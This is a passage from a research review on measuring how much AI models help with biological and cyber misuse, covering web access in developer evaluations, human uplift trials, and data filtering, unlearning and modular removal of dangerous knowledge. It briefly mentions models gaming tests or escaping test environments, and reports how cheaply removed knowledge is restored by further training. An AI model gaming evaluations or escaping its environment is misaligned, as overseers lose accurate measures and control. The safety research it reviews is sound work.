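Which view is right depends on the threat. One condition for OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity level is the ability to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in well-protected systems. An unknown flaw has no published solution, so a score that includes copied solutions is misleading. OpenAI's High level for biology concerns help for novices with known threats. A user with a search agent can find published research on those threats, so a test without search could miss much of the help.

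SecureBio's assessment of the ChatGPT agent supports this second point. According to OpenAI, SecureBio found that the agent performed at roughly o3's level on tasks that didn't benefit much from gathering and analysing several sources, and better on tasks that did. SecureBio considered this ability particularly useful to a malicious user. On ten World-Class Biology questions that relied mainly on searching the literature, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. The sample is small, and SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which exaggerates the gap. On 15 hard virology questions chosen in a similar way, the agent did no better than o3, which makes it less likely that the agent was just a better model overall.

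With browsing, deep research scored 91% on the collegiate hacking challenges, including copied flags. That score shows how it performs on systems with published solutions, but doesn't reliably indicate how it would do on a new system. The 55% score without browsing, or the filtered rate of 39% per try, is a better guide to that. A defender of old, unpatched software might reasonably worry about the 91% score, since attackers can also read published solutions.

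OpenAI used both approaches in the ChatGPT agent card. To check how often the agent states false facts, it compared the agent with a version of o3 that could browse, because the agent always has web access. For the hacking challenges, it compared the models without browsing to prevent "lookup-based solutions". These choices are consistent because the first test measures how reliable the product is, while the second checks whether the model can solve the problem itself.

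A high score doesn't measure uplift, even when evaluators count looked-up answers as part of the capability, because a person with an ordinary search engine might have found the same page.

### What developers disclose

Separating memory from retrieval requires scores for the same model on the same test with search on and off. OpenAI's 2026 documents contain less of this information than its 2025 documents. The table summarises their written descriptions of web access.

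| Model | Biology tests | Hacking tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deep research, February 2025 | Both conditions on several tests | Both conditions, and again without contaminated attempts |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Mostly with browsing; an unquantified gain on one test | Without browsing |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | Both conditions | Browsing allowed for the adapted version, with answer sites blocked |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Not stated for the four main tests; web access on two design tests | Not stated for the capture-the-flag test |
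| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Not stated for the four main tests; web search on one design test | Some tests offline, one with web access |

The deep research card comes closest to what a reader would need, but OpenAI gives the scores with and without browsing only for whole tests, not for each question, which hides any answers that browsing made worse. For the version without safety training, OpenAI also adjusted the settings and tools to improve hacking results, but only in the runs without browsing, so that comparison isn't entirely fair.

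Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss with and without browsing to learn whether releasing it would add to the danger from open-weight models already available. They considered gpt-oss without browsing the fairest match for its rivals, and found that another open model already scored about as high on most biology tests. On SecureBio's tests, the versions of gpt-oss adapted to be as dangerous as possible scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Both comparisons matter because users can connect an open-weight model to a search engine.

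The ChatGPT agent card shows another problem with testing live products. Partway through SecureBio's work, the agent seemed to switch from making long series of searches to answering after a single step of about 15 seconds, and its scores on two tests fell below o3's. A label such as "with browsing" therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent browsed, and the number of searches it made would be more informative.

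In describing the four biology tests behind GPT-5.6's "High" rating, OpenAI doesn't say whether the model could search the web. It does report how scores change with the amount of reasoning, which it didn't do in the deep research card. Readers can see how much extra reasoning improves the virology score, but not how much of that score would remain without the web. Three of the four tests use unpublished questions, so copied answers are unlikely to be a serious problem, but the model could still have either remembered the relevant biology or looked it up.

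The missing information matters more for the hacking results. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 96.7% of 63 publicly available challenges, which OpenAI chose because an earlier model had rarely solved them. OpenAI describes the Linux machine and hacking tools that the model could use, but doesn't mention whether it could browse or whether any sites were blocked. Browsing had added 36 points to deep research's score on collegiate-level challenges, so the 96.7% could reflect skill, published write-ups or both. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired the test as saturated.

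OpenAI did more to rule out memory in its tests of GPT-6 Astra. The model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspected the score was inflated, because the flaws were old enough to have appeared in the training data. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one from memory and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. On another test, built from 19 privately developed programs, Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four tries and Sol solved 68.7%. These results are good evidence that Astra's advantage doesn't come only from remembering more old flaws.

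A cutoff date rules out memory, much as the recent questions in *LiveBrowseComp* do, but it doesn't rule out retrieval. Flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 were public by the time of the test, so a model with web access might have found discussions of them. OpenAI doesn't describe the web access for this test. It does say that ExploitGym, a larger test of the same kind, kept the model offline throughout. The security company Irregular also tested Astra without public internet access.

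OpenAI has reasons other than contamination to test offline. It says the restrictions on ExploitGym help prevent models from gaming the test or escaping the test environment. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company ended internet access in frontier training after a series of incidents in 2026. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published that October, covers evaluation as well as training and distinguishes these research settings from those in which customers use its released models.

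OpenAI gave Astra web access in its most demanding hacking tests, which required it to attack a widely used browser and an operating system. Experts supervised but could not offer ideas. Astra found flaws that nobody had reported and built working attacks on both targets. It could have looked up background information, but there was no published solution to copy. Memory and retrieval may both have contributed, and it is impossible to tell how much each did without an offline run. The distinction between them matters less for the Critical threshold, which covers models with tools.

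## Does a model help people beyond what internet search already gives them?

To answer this question, researchers give one group of people web search and a model, give another group web search alone, and compare the results. The group without the model is called an internet-only control. The model's uplift is then:

uplift = average score with web and model − average score with web alone

Both groups can reach the same published pages, so the difference in their results estimates what the model adds to those pages. This estimate combines everything the model does for its user, including recalling facts and selecting, explaining and reasoning about sources.

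Suppose the task is to find out when the Tarnwick Lock Museum opened. If everyone in the control group finds the museum's history page, the model adds nothing to accuracy, even if the year is stored in its weights. If most of the group misses the page, the model could help by recalling the year, suggesting a better search, explaining an unclear passage, or combining information from two pages. Any of these could raise the score by the same amount, so the trial can't show which kind of help the user received.

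An internet-only control is also close to the baselines that developers use. OpenAI's biology threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, when models were much weaker.

A study by Amazon researchers, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, shows why the control matters. In it, 527 non-experts wrote plans for hypothetical attacks, which nobody carried out. Experts who didn't know which plans had involved a model graded them. They rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of the biology cases and 68% of the radiological ones. But only the radiological plans showed material uplift, which the researchers defined as a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the scale. In biology, the model sometimes taught like an expert without making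 people's plans measurably better than search did. (Amazon added safeguards for the radiological case, and the revised model no longer exceeded the threshold.)

The study required a gain in two comparisons. The first compared people who had the model from the start with people who only searched. The second followed people who searched on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second day. The second comparison is weaker by itself because the search-only group did not return for another day, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra time.

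### Trials with written tasks

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 and the internet, while the other half could use only the internet. Everyone answered five written research questions, and most finished in about three hours. Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy, on a 10-point scale, than experts without it. For students, the difference was 0.25 points. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the trial was so small that it could detect only very large effects.

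GPT-4 had no browsing in this trial, so participants did all the searching themselves. Their search histories suggested that relevant papers were easier to find than OpenAI had expected, so the model had less to add. OpenAI gave the experts a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions and gave the students the ordinary one, so the experts' larger gain doesn't show that models help experts more.

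Two years later, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect with models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. They used eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten people without science backgrounds answered the written questions over two months, alternating between search alone and search with models. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming skills did the longer coding and design tasks, usually one each, in a single condition. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half per question to 13 hours for the longest task.

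Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). The ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4. The table gives some of the individual results.

| Task set | Search only | Search and models | Experts without models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
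| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| A coding task on DNA design | 16.7% | 77.8% | Not given |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | Not given |

Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But the comparison favours the novices, because they had up to 90 minutes for each virology or pathogen question, while the experts had 15 to 30.

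Models helped participants on every one of the eight task sets except the long virology task, which was also the only one for which the researchers gave participants the key published paper. Scale AI, which ran the study with SecureBio and others, thinks this probably reduced the models' advantage. If so, much of the uplift on the other tasks may have come from finding or recalling the right information, which the paper made unnecessary here. That would fit the results of Gu and colleagues, whose models benefited more from stored knowledge when looking for pages than when reading them. But this is only one task with about 15 participants, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

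Zhang and colleagues also examined how the models had helped. Participants most often named explanations of concepts (35%) or finding information (25%) as the most useful help, and only 12% named spotting errors. But when a language model classified the written responses, correction of major errors was 37 percentage points more common with model access. This estimate is very uncertain (95% interval about 6 to 67 points), but it suggests that users' own accounts are an unreliable measure of what the model contributed.

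People often did worse than the models they were using. On a molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25.3%, while a model alone scored 49.2%. An uplift trial therefore measures what people get from a model, which can be much less than the model can do. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the interaction between person and model. But there were only 18 questions, and contamination may have contributed because a few participants had found questions from the set online.

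### Better protocols that would still fail

Anthropic ran a harder written trial for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. The participants were biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or defence. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure already in the scientific literature. Six had only the internet, ten also had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had a version of Mythos Preview without its usual refusals. Anthropic gave the model search and research tools, so its help could have come from its weights or from pages it had fetched.

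The marking scheme listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of them, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet-only group, but doesn't give the size of the difference in its written account. No participant produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures.

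So a model can clearly raise people's written scores without anyone reaching a workable result. Anthropic had set the threshold for a notable result at fewer than 1.8 critical failures on average, and it stresses that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out. The people also contributed little, since the model working alone as an agent averaged 4.0 critical failures over five runs, slightly fewer than the people it had assisted.

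### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether models help people do physical laboratory work. The research nonprofit Active Site ran the trial between June and August 2025 with 153 novices, mostly undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory and had to work out for themselves which methods and materials to use. Staff assessed their samples without knowing which group each person was in.

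The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks that together model the work of building a virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for these and two other tasks.

| Task | Search only | Search and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
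| Producing a low-risk virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

In the bottom row, five people finished in the search-only group and four in the group with models. Two more successes in the model group would have reversed the order. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the search-only group and 27% of the model group would finish, which is a much larger effect and many more people finishing than the study found.

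More detailed measures favoured the models. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The model group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the main measure, which they chose in advance. The estimate suggests a modest benefit but is also compatible with no benefit or a slight disadvantage.

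### Why the written and laboratory results differ

Zhang and colleagues found a 3.4-fold gain, which is above that entire interval. Both trials used models from mid-2025, so better models can't explain the gap. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, compares the trials and concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

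An obvious explanation is that models can supply written knowledge but not practical skill. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for techniques that are easier to learn by watching than by reading. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two studies, similarly argues that the cognitive barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones.

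The results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation very well. Growing cells requires sterile technique and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, and Hong and colleagues had expected it to be hard to learn without a teacher. But more than half of the search-only group succeeded, and models helped more with this task than with any other. Assembling DNA involved more written analysis. Participants had the relevant sequences and had to choose the right pieces and materials, which is largely in-context reasoning, and the models often got this wrong. People who used models requested materials sooner than the search-only group, but were about equally likely to request the right ones.

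*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), published in November by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, supports this reading. Its analysis of the participants' conversations found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so lack of practical skill was not the only barrier. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice in the paper's comparison.

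Wrong advice also costs more in a laboratory. On a written test, one wrong answer loses one mark, while a wrong choice of material can waste days and stop all later work. Novices are badly placed to notice such mistakes. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants with models who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time. (The controls did worse, at about 35%.)

Who writes the question may also matter. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in biology benchmarks, using the right technical terms. An expert who writes a troubleshooting question has already decided which details to include. A novice whose cells are dying has to notice what might be relevant and describe it, and may leave out the detail the model needs to find the fault. The model then has a worse question and poorer context than it would on a test.

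These results don't show that the need for practical skill will keep protecting against misuse. Some of the difficulty came from mistakes that better models may not make. Neither trial covers the case that *From Protocol to Pipette* describes as the next important one, in which a novice uses AI to design the work, and trained staff or automated equipment carry it out.

### Objections to the trials

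Internet-only control groups get less help than many people would in practice. Hong and colleagues blocked email, messaging and AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. Participants could read online forums but not post on them. A student who can ask a laboratory technician for help needs a model less, so the trial may overstate what a model adds for that student. The restriction is more realistic for misuse, since someone planning an attack has good reason not to ask for help.

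Some control participants may also have had more help than intended. Four of the 76 people in the search-only group said they had occasionally used AI, though excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues recorded model use on their own platform but couldn't rule out use elsewhere. Any AI use by the control group would make the measured uplift too small.

Small samples are a more serious problem. Most of the written results in the study by Zhang and colleagues come from ten people. Many of the ten were paid staff, and some participants in the study had experience testing or prompting models, so they may have used the models better than most novices would. The control group in Anthropic's trial had only six people. Anthropic's results for different models also show how much such trials can vary. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, while an earlier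 group using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, though the earlier group had four days to use its 16 hours and the later one had three.

The laboratory trial, with 153 participants, was too small for its main measure. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence against a moderate effect, although it makes a very large one unlikely.

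Another objection is that some of the models could search too. In the GPT-4 trial, participants had to supply any published page the model used. Zhang and colleagues gave their participants Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, but limited them to one request an hour. Mythos Preview also had search tools. None of these trials had a second group use the same model without search, so they can't show how much of the uplift would disappear if the developer turned search off or removed knowledge from the weights. This doesn't make the estimates wrong, because a person deciding whether to use a model for harm gets the whole product, and the control group shows what that person could do without it.

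The laboratory trial also used older models. It began with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only on day 28. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models give more accurate advice, which suggests that a repeat might show more uplift, but better advice helps only if people ask for it and follow it. In the original trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, and people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. In its card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant uplift over an internet-only group of non-experts in a chemistry exercise. The card gives no figures and does not list the virology protocol trial among its evaluations.

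Luca Righetti, who helped run the laboratory trial, writes in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. The trial took eight weeks to run and more than a year of work by a team of four, and it cost $1.9 million. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests that developers run on every model. Under that plan, a developer might release a model before learning that it gives dangerous help. It could then strengthen the safeguards on a model it hosts itself, but it couldn't recall an open-weight one.

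## How is dangerous knowledge kept out of a model's weights, and how is that checked?

A developer can't recall an open-weight model, but it can try to limit the dangerous knowledge in the weights before release. It can filter the training data, use unlearning, or confine what the model learns about a subject to a part of the network that can then be deleted. All three approaches are meant to make M(q), the closed-book answer, worse on one subject without making it worse on anything else.

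### Removing documents before training

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a filtering experiment at Anthropic. They scored every training document for harmfulness using a classifier, a small language model trained to recognise material about CBRN weapons. They discarded documents above a chosen score and trained a new model on the rest. For comparison, they trained a matching model on the same number of unfiltered examples.

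On WMDP's multiple-choice questions, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%. Random guessing scores 25%, so the researchers compared how far each model was above that level:

1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 1 − 5.8 / 8.7 = 33%

Filtering lowered the model's accuracy by only 2.9 points, which was a third of its advantage over guessing. It caused no significant drop in general knowledge, natural science, code or prose, although the results for mathematics were noisier. The unfiltered model did so badly that it had little accuracy to lose, and the experiment can't show what the same filter would do to a model that scores over 80%, as some now do.

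The experiment also shows how hard it is to judge a filter without training a model on the data it leaves. Chen and colleagues first compared classifiers on documents written by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions about what counts as harmful, did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. F1 measures how well a classifier catches harmful documents without flagging harmless ones, and a perfect score is 1. The small trained classifier scored 0.94. But when the researchers added the instructed classifier as a second step in filtering real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than the model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

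Developers can also remove only some of the material on a subject. Wallace and colleagues report that, for gpt-oss, OpenAI reused the CBRN filters from an earlier model and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. To test the effect of the cut, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model with similar general abilities that hadn't had the same cut. They trained both models to stop refusing and expected o4-mini to do better in biology, but it didn't. They describe the biology performance of gpt-oss as "not off trend".

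A likely reason is that many documents repeat the same facts. If ten documents state a fact and each has an even chance of being dropped, the chance of losing all ten is 1 in 1,024. Halving the data would therefore mostly remove facts that appear once or twice. The comparison is fairly rough, because the two models may differ in other ways that hide a small effect, but it gives little reason to rely on removing only part of the data on a subject.

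### Removing individual words

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one sentence needs removing. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens. They labelled a sample of text with a tool that shows which concepts are active inside a language model, then used the labels to train a small classifier to scan the rest. One version of the filter let the model read the flagged tokens but didn't train it to predict them. The other replaced them with a placeholder.

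The researchers' models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have measurable dangerous capabilities, so the researchers used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They tried to remove it while preserving knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject.

Rathi and Radford's main measure was prediction loss, the negative average log probability a model assigns to the tokens that actually come next, so a lower loss means better prediction. For each filtered model, they calculated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with placeholders predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models.

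Prediction improves slowly as computation grows, so a 7,000-fold difference in computation reflects a moderate difference in loss, not a 7,000-fold difference in knowledge. On two sets of medical exam questions, the models scored near chance with either kind of filtering, so those exams could hardly show the difference between document filtering (30-fold) and token filtering (7,000-fold). Written answers to everyday health questions showed it more clearly. A language model grader rated the answers after token filtering at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's, and the damage from document filtering was milder. One answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Biology scores fell only slightly.

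Token filtering did not stop the model from learning which questions to refuse, which can be a risk when a model has never read about a subject. After training to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model trained with placeholders refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model learned the distinction poorly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

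Token filtering is sensitive to mistakes by the classifier. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added wrong labels, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by discarding anything even slightly suspicious, but then the model gets worse at everything else.

### Unlearning, and whether the knowledge is gone

Filtering requires a new training run, so it can't help with a model that already exists. The unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP starts from a finished model. As a model reads, each layer of its network produces a set of numbers, called activations, that later layers use to predict the next token. The method adjusts the weights so that hazardous text no longer produces useful activations, while ordinary text produces the same ones as before. In outline, it minimises

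‖new activations on hazardous text − target‖² + α × ‖new activations on ordinary text − old activations on ordinary text‖²

where α sets how strongly the method protects everything else. In the first version, the target came from shifting the old activations in the direction that distinguishes a prompt beginning "You are a novice" from one beginning "You are an expert". The version that later researchers use, called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), pushes the activations towards a random direction instead.

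The first version lowered the score of Yi-34B, an open model, on WMDP's biology questions from 76.3% to 30.9%. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%. The side effects were mostly in neighbouring subjects. In a smaller model, the method also removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which Li and colleagues had hoped to keep.

A score near chance can mean that the knowledge is gone or that the model can no longer access it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a way to tell which. Under their strict definition, removal is complete only if the weights contain no information about the answer. For example, a model that had truly lost the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 should have ended up with the same weights, apart from random variation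 in training, if the year had been 1949. Formally, the mutual information I(U(θ), Y) must be zero, where Y is the answer, θ is the weights before unlearning and U(θ) is the weights afterwards.

Nobody can directly measure whether unlearned facts remain in a large model's weights, so Deeb and Roger used an approximate test. They took facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they trained the model again on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. Since the model couldn't have inferred the held-back answers from the facts it was retrained on, any it could now give must have been in its weights all along.

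They tried RMU and two other methods, mostly on Llama 3 8B. After the retraining, accuracy on the held-back facts was at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same retraining. This ratio slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing on four-option questions scores 25% on average. If the original model scored 80%, guessing would give a ratio of 31%, while a ratio of 88% would mean a score of about 70%. The methods had hidden most of the information, and such suppression has often been reversible in other studies too.

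The result also weakens the evidence from Li and colleagues, who used simple classifiers and found almost no trace of the right answers inside their unlearned models. Deeb and Roger point out that such classifiers also fail to find the information in RMU models that can still be made to reveal it.

Unlearning can also look better than it is when experiments use invented facts, which researchers must first teach the model in an extra round of training. Deeb and Roger tried this with random birthdays. Their results suggest that such tests may overestimate how robust unlearning is for facts learned in the main training, the kind that matter for dangerous knowledge.

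### A part of the network that can be switched off

Filtering and unlearning both produce a model with one fixed set of knowledge. This is a drawback when some users need a dangerous subject, as vaccine researchers need virology. A developer could train one model with virology and another without it, but each combination of subjects would need its own training run.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a cheaper method called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. The work comes from the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. It builds on an idea from *Gradient Routing* (2024), which is to choose which training data changes which part of a network. (A gradient is the calculated correction that training applies to the weights.)

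GRAM adds a small module to each layer for every sensitive subject. General text mostly trains the shared weights. When the model trains on a virology paper, it uses both the shared weights and the virology module to predict the next token. The resulting update always changes the module but only sometimes changes the shared weights (half the time in the main experiment). Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers, instead describes the shared weights as frozen for such text. Training on general text also occasionally switches on a random module, so that the model's general ability doesn't depend on which modules are present. Afterwards, the developer can delete the virology module or leave it in place for a trusted laboratory. With four subjects, each on or off, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 models.

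Roland and colleagues measured the results with a "compute ratio". A ratio of 1 means that a model predicts text on a subject as well as an ordinary model trained on everything, and 0.5 means that it does as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. In a small test on children's stories, the model had a ratio of 0.99 on a topic whose module was on and 0.61 on another topic whose module was off. A model trained without any stories on that second topic had a ratio of 0.65. The last two ratios are well above zero because a model that has learned to write stories can predict much of any story.

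The more realistic test used a model with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject, and general performance stayed close to the ordinary model's. A small amount of further training brought back little more knowledge than it did in models trained on filtered data, but it mostly reversed the effect of MaxEnt, a recent unlearning method.

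In the main comparison, GRAM performed about as well as LoRA, a simpler alternative in which the developer trains a model on filtered data and then adds a small removable component for each subject. GRAM did better when several subjects were switched on together and when half the training data had no subject labels. A filter treats an unlabelled virology paper as general text, so the model learns from it. GRAM keeps every module active for unlabelled text, and the virology module seems to absorb much of the paper's content. The average ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. However, the researchers removed the labels at random, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss unusual documents. Roland and colleagues list errors of that kind as an open question.

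Roland and colleagues also found that removal had more effect, compared with an ordinary model of the same size, as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They note in their summary that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. A developer that wants to stay below a fixed threshold of danger therefore can't rely on the widening gap, because both models improve as they grow.

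Nobody has tested GRAM at the scale of the leading models, or studied how it interacts with the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Some hazardous knowledge may be so entangled with ordinary science that no method can separate the two. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

### How long the removal lasts

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so removing dangerous knowledge from the weights can only make that knowledge harder to recover. Two studies from late 2026 measured how hard it is to recover.

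Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. They removed medical documents from the training data, then used some of them at regular intervals during training to make the model less likely to produce that text. At about 1 billion parameters, their model needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model with filtering alone to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. This ratio grew with model size, from about three in the smallest model.

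The amounts are still small. The filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens, roughly one book, and the DETER model needed 2.09 million, or about twenty books. Every method in the study, including token filtering and RMU, lost its effect on prediction loss within the further training that Glarou and Jaggi allowed. Needing twenty books of text instead of one is a much bigger obstacle, but it is unlikely to stop a determined group.

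*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn from protein sequences instead of human language. Developers usually release these models openly, and someone could misuse them to design dangerous pathogens. Filtering the training data is a common safeguard. To study it, the researchers, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio, trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the data.

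The filter made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, especially the larger models, while their predictions for other proteins barely changed. When the researchers removed only some viral families, the damage was mostly limited to those families. But further training on the missing data restored almost all of the lost performance, and the computing time cost less than $80 even for the largest model.

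That cost rose with model size, so it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. It also excludes the work of finding and preparing the data, which is easy here because viral protein sequences are mostly public. For subjects whose key documents are hard to obtain, data could be a greater barrier than computing, so Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to data as well as to models.

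Studies disagree about whether filtering is more durable in larger models. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a greater share of their original training to recover, while Rathi and Radford found that they needed a smaller share. The studies covered different subjects, and Maiwald and colleagues trained models of every size on the same amount of data, whereas Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. It is therefore too early to assume that filtering will last longer in larger models.

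### What closed-book scores and prediction loss can establish

| Study | Subject removed | Largest model (parameters) | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | CBRN weapons | Described only as medium-sized | Multiple-choice accuracy |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.8 billion | Prediction loss, exam questions, written answers |
| Li and colleagues | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 34 billion | Multiple-choice accuracy |
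| Deeb and Roger | Dates, exam subjects and WMDP facts | 8 billion in the main tests | Multiple-choice accuracy after further training |
| Roland and colleagues | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp | 5 billion | Prediction loss |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 1 billion | Prediction loss on medical text and on correct answers |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | Prediction loss, predicted effects of mutations |

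These studies measure closed-book answers, prediction loss or something close to them. None reports giving the model the missing material together with the question.

Such measures work well for showing that removal made a difference. When two models differ only in whether their training data included a subject, a gap between them on that subject must come from the data. A gap that persists through some further training, as it did for filtering and GRAM, is decent evidence that the knowledge is absent rather than suppressed. A closed-book score also approximates what a user would get from a model with no search tool, provided the user has no relevant documents to paste in.

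Prediction loss is less useful for checking whether a particular fact is missing, because it averages over every token. Suppose an article mentions twice that the Tarnwick Lock Museum opened in 1964. The model needs stored knowledge to predict the year the first time, but it can copy the year from earlier in the text the second time, so the loss there partly measures reading. Predicting words such as "the" and "opened" depends mostly on knowing English. When Roland and colleagues deleted a module, the extra loss was concentrated on a small number of subject-specific tokens. A model could therefore become noticeably worse at predicting virology papers on average and still recall the one detail that matters to an attacker.

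Loss also doesn't always track performance on questions. In Glarou and Jaggi's study, further training brought both the filtered model and the DETER model to the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers. Even with more training after that, the DETER model remained worse than the filtered one at predicting the right answers to medical questions. The "twenty books" figure may therefore understate what it takes to recover useful medical knowledge.

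Medicine, Lisp and children's stories are safe stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, and small models can learn enough about them to measure. But medicine is a broad subject covered in many documents, while the most dangerous knowledge may appear in only a few. A narrow subject could be easier to remove because there is less to find, or harder because a few missed documents might be enough to teach it.

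The most important limitation is that a low M(q) after filtering is weak evidence about M(c, q), the answer when someone supplies a document on the missing subject. All these methods try to preserve general ability, including the reading, reasoning and background science that a model would use to understand such a document. Chen and colleagues leave it to future work to find out how much of the lost capability prompting could restore. Maiwald and colleagues list learning from context and retrieval among the possibilities they didn't test. Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable models might learn a filtered subject from a few examples supplied by a search tool.

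## What can a model that lacks the knowledge do when the information is supplied?

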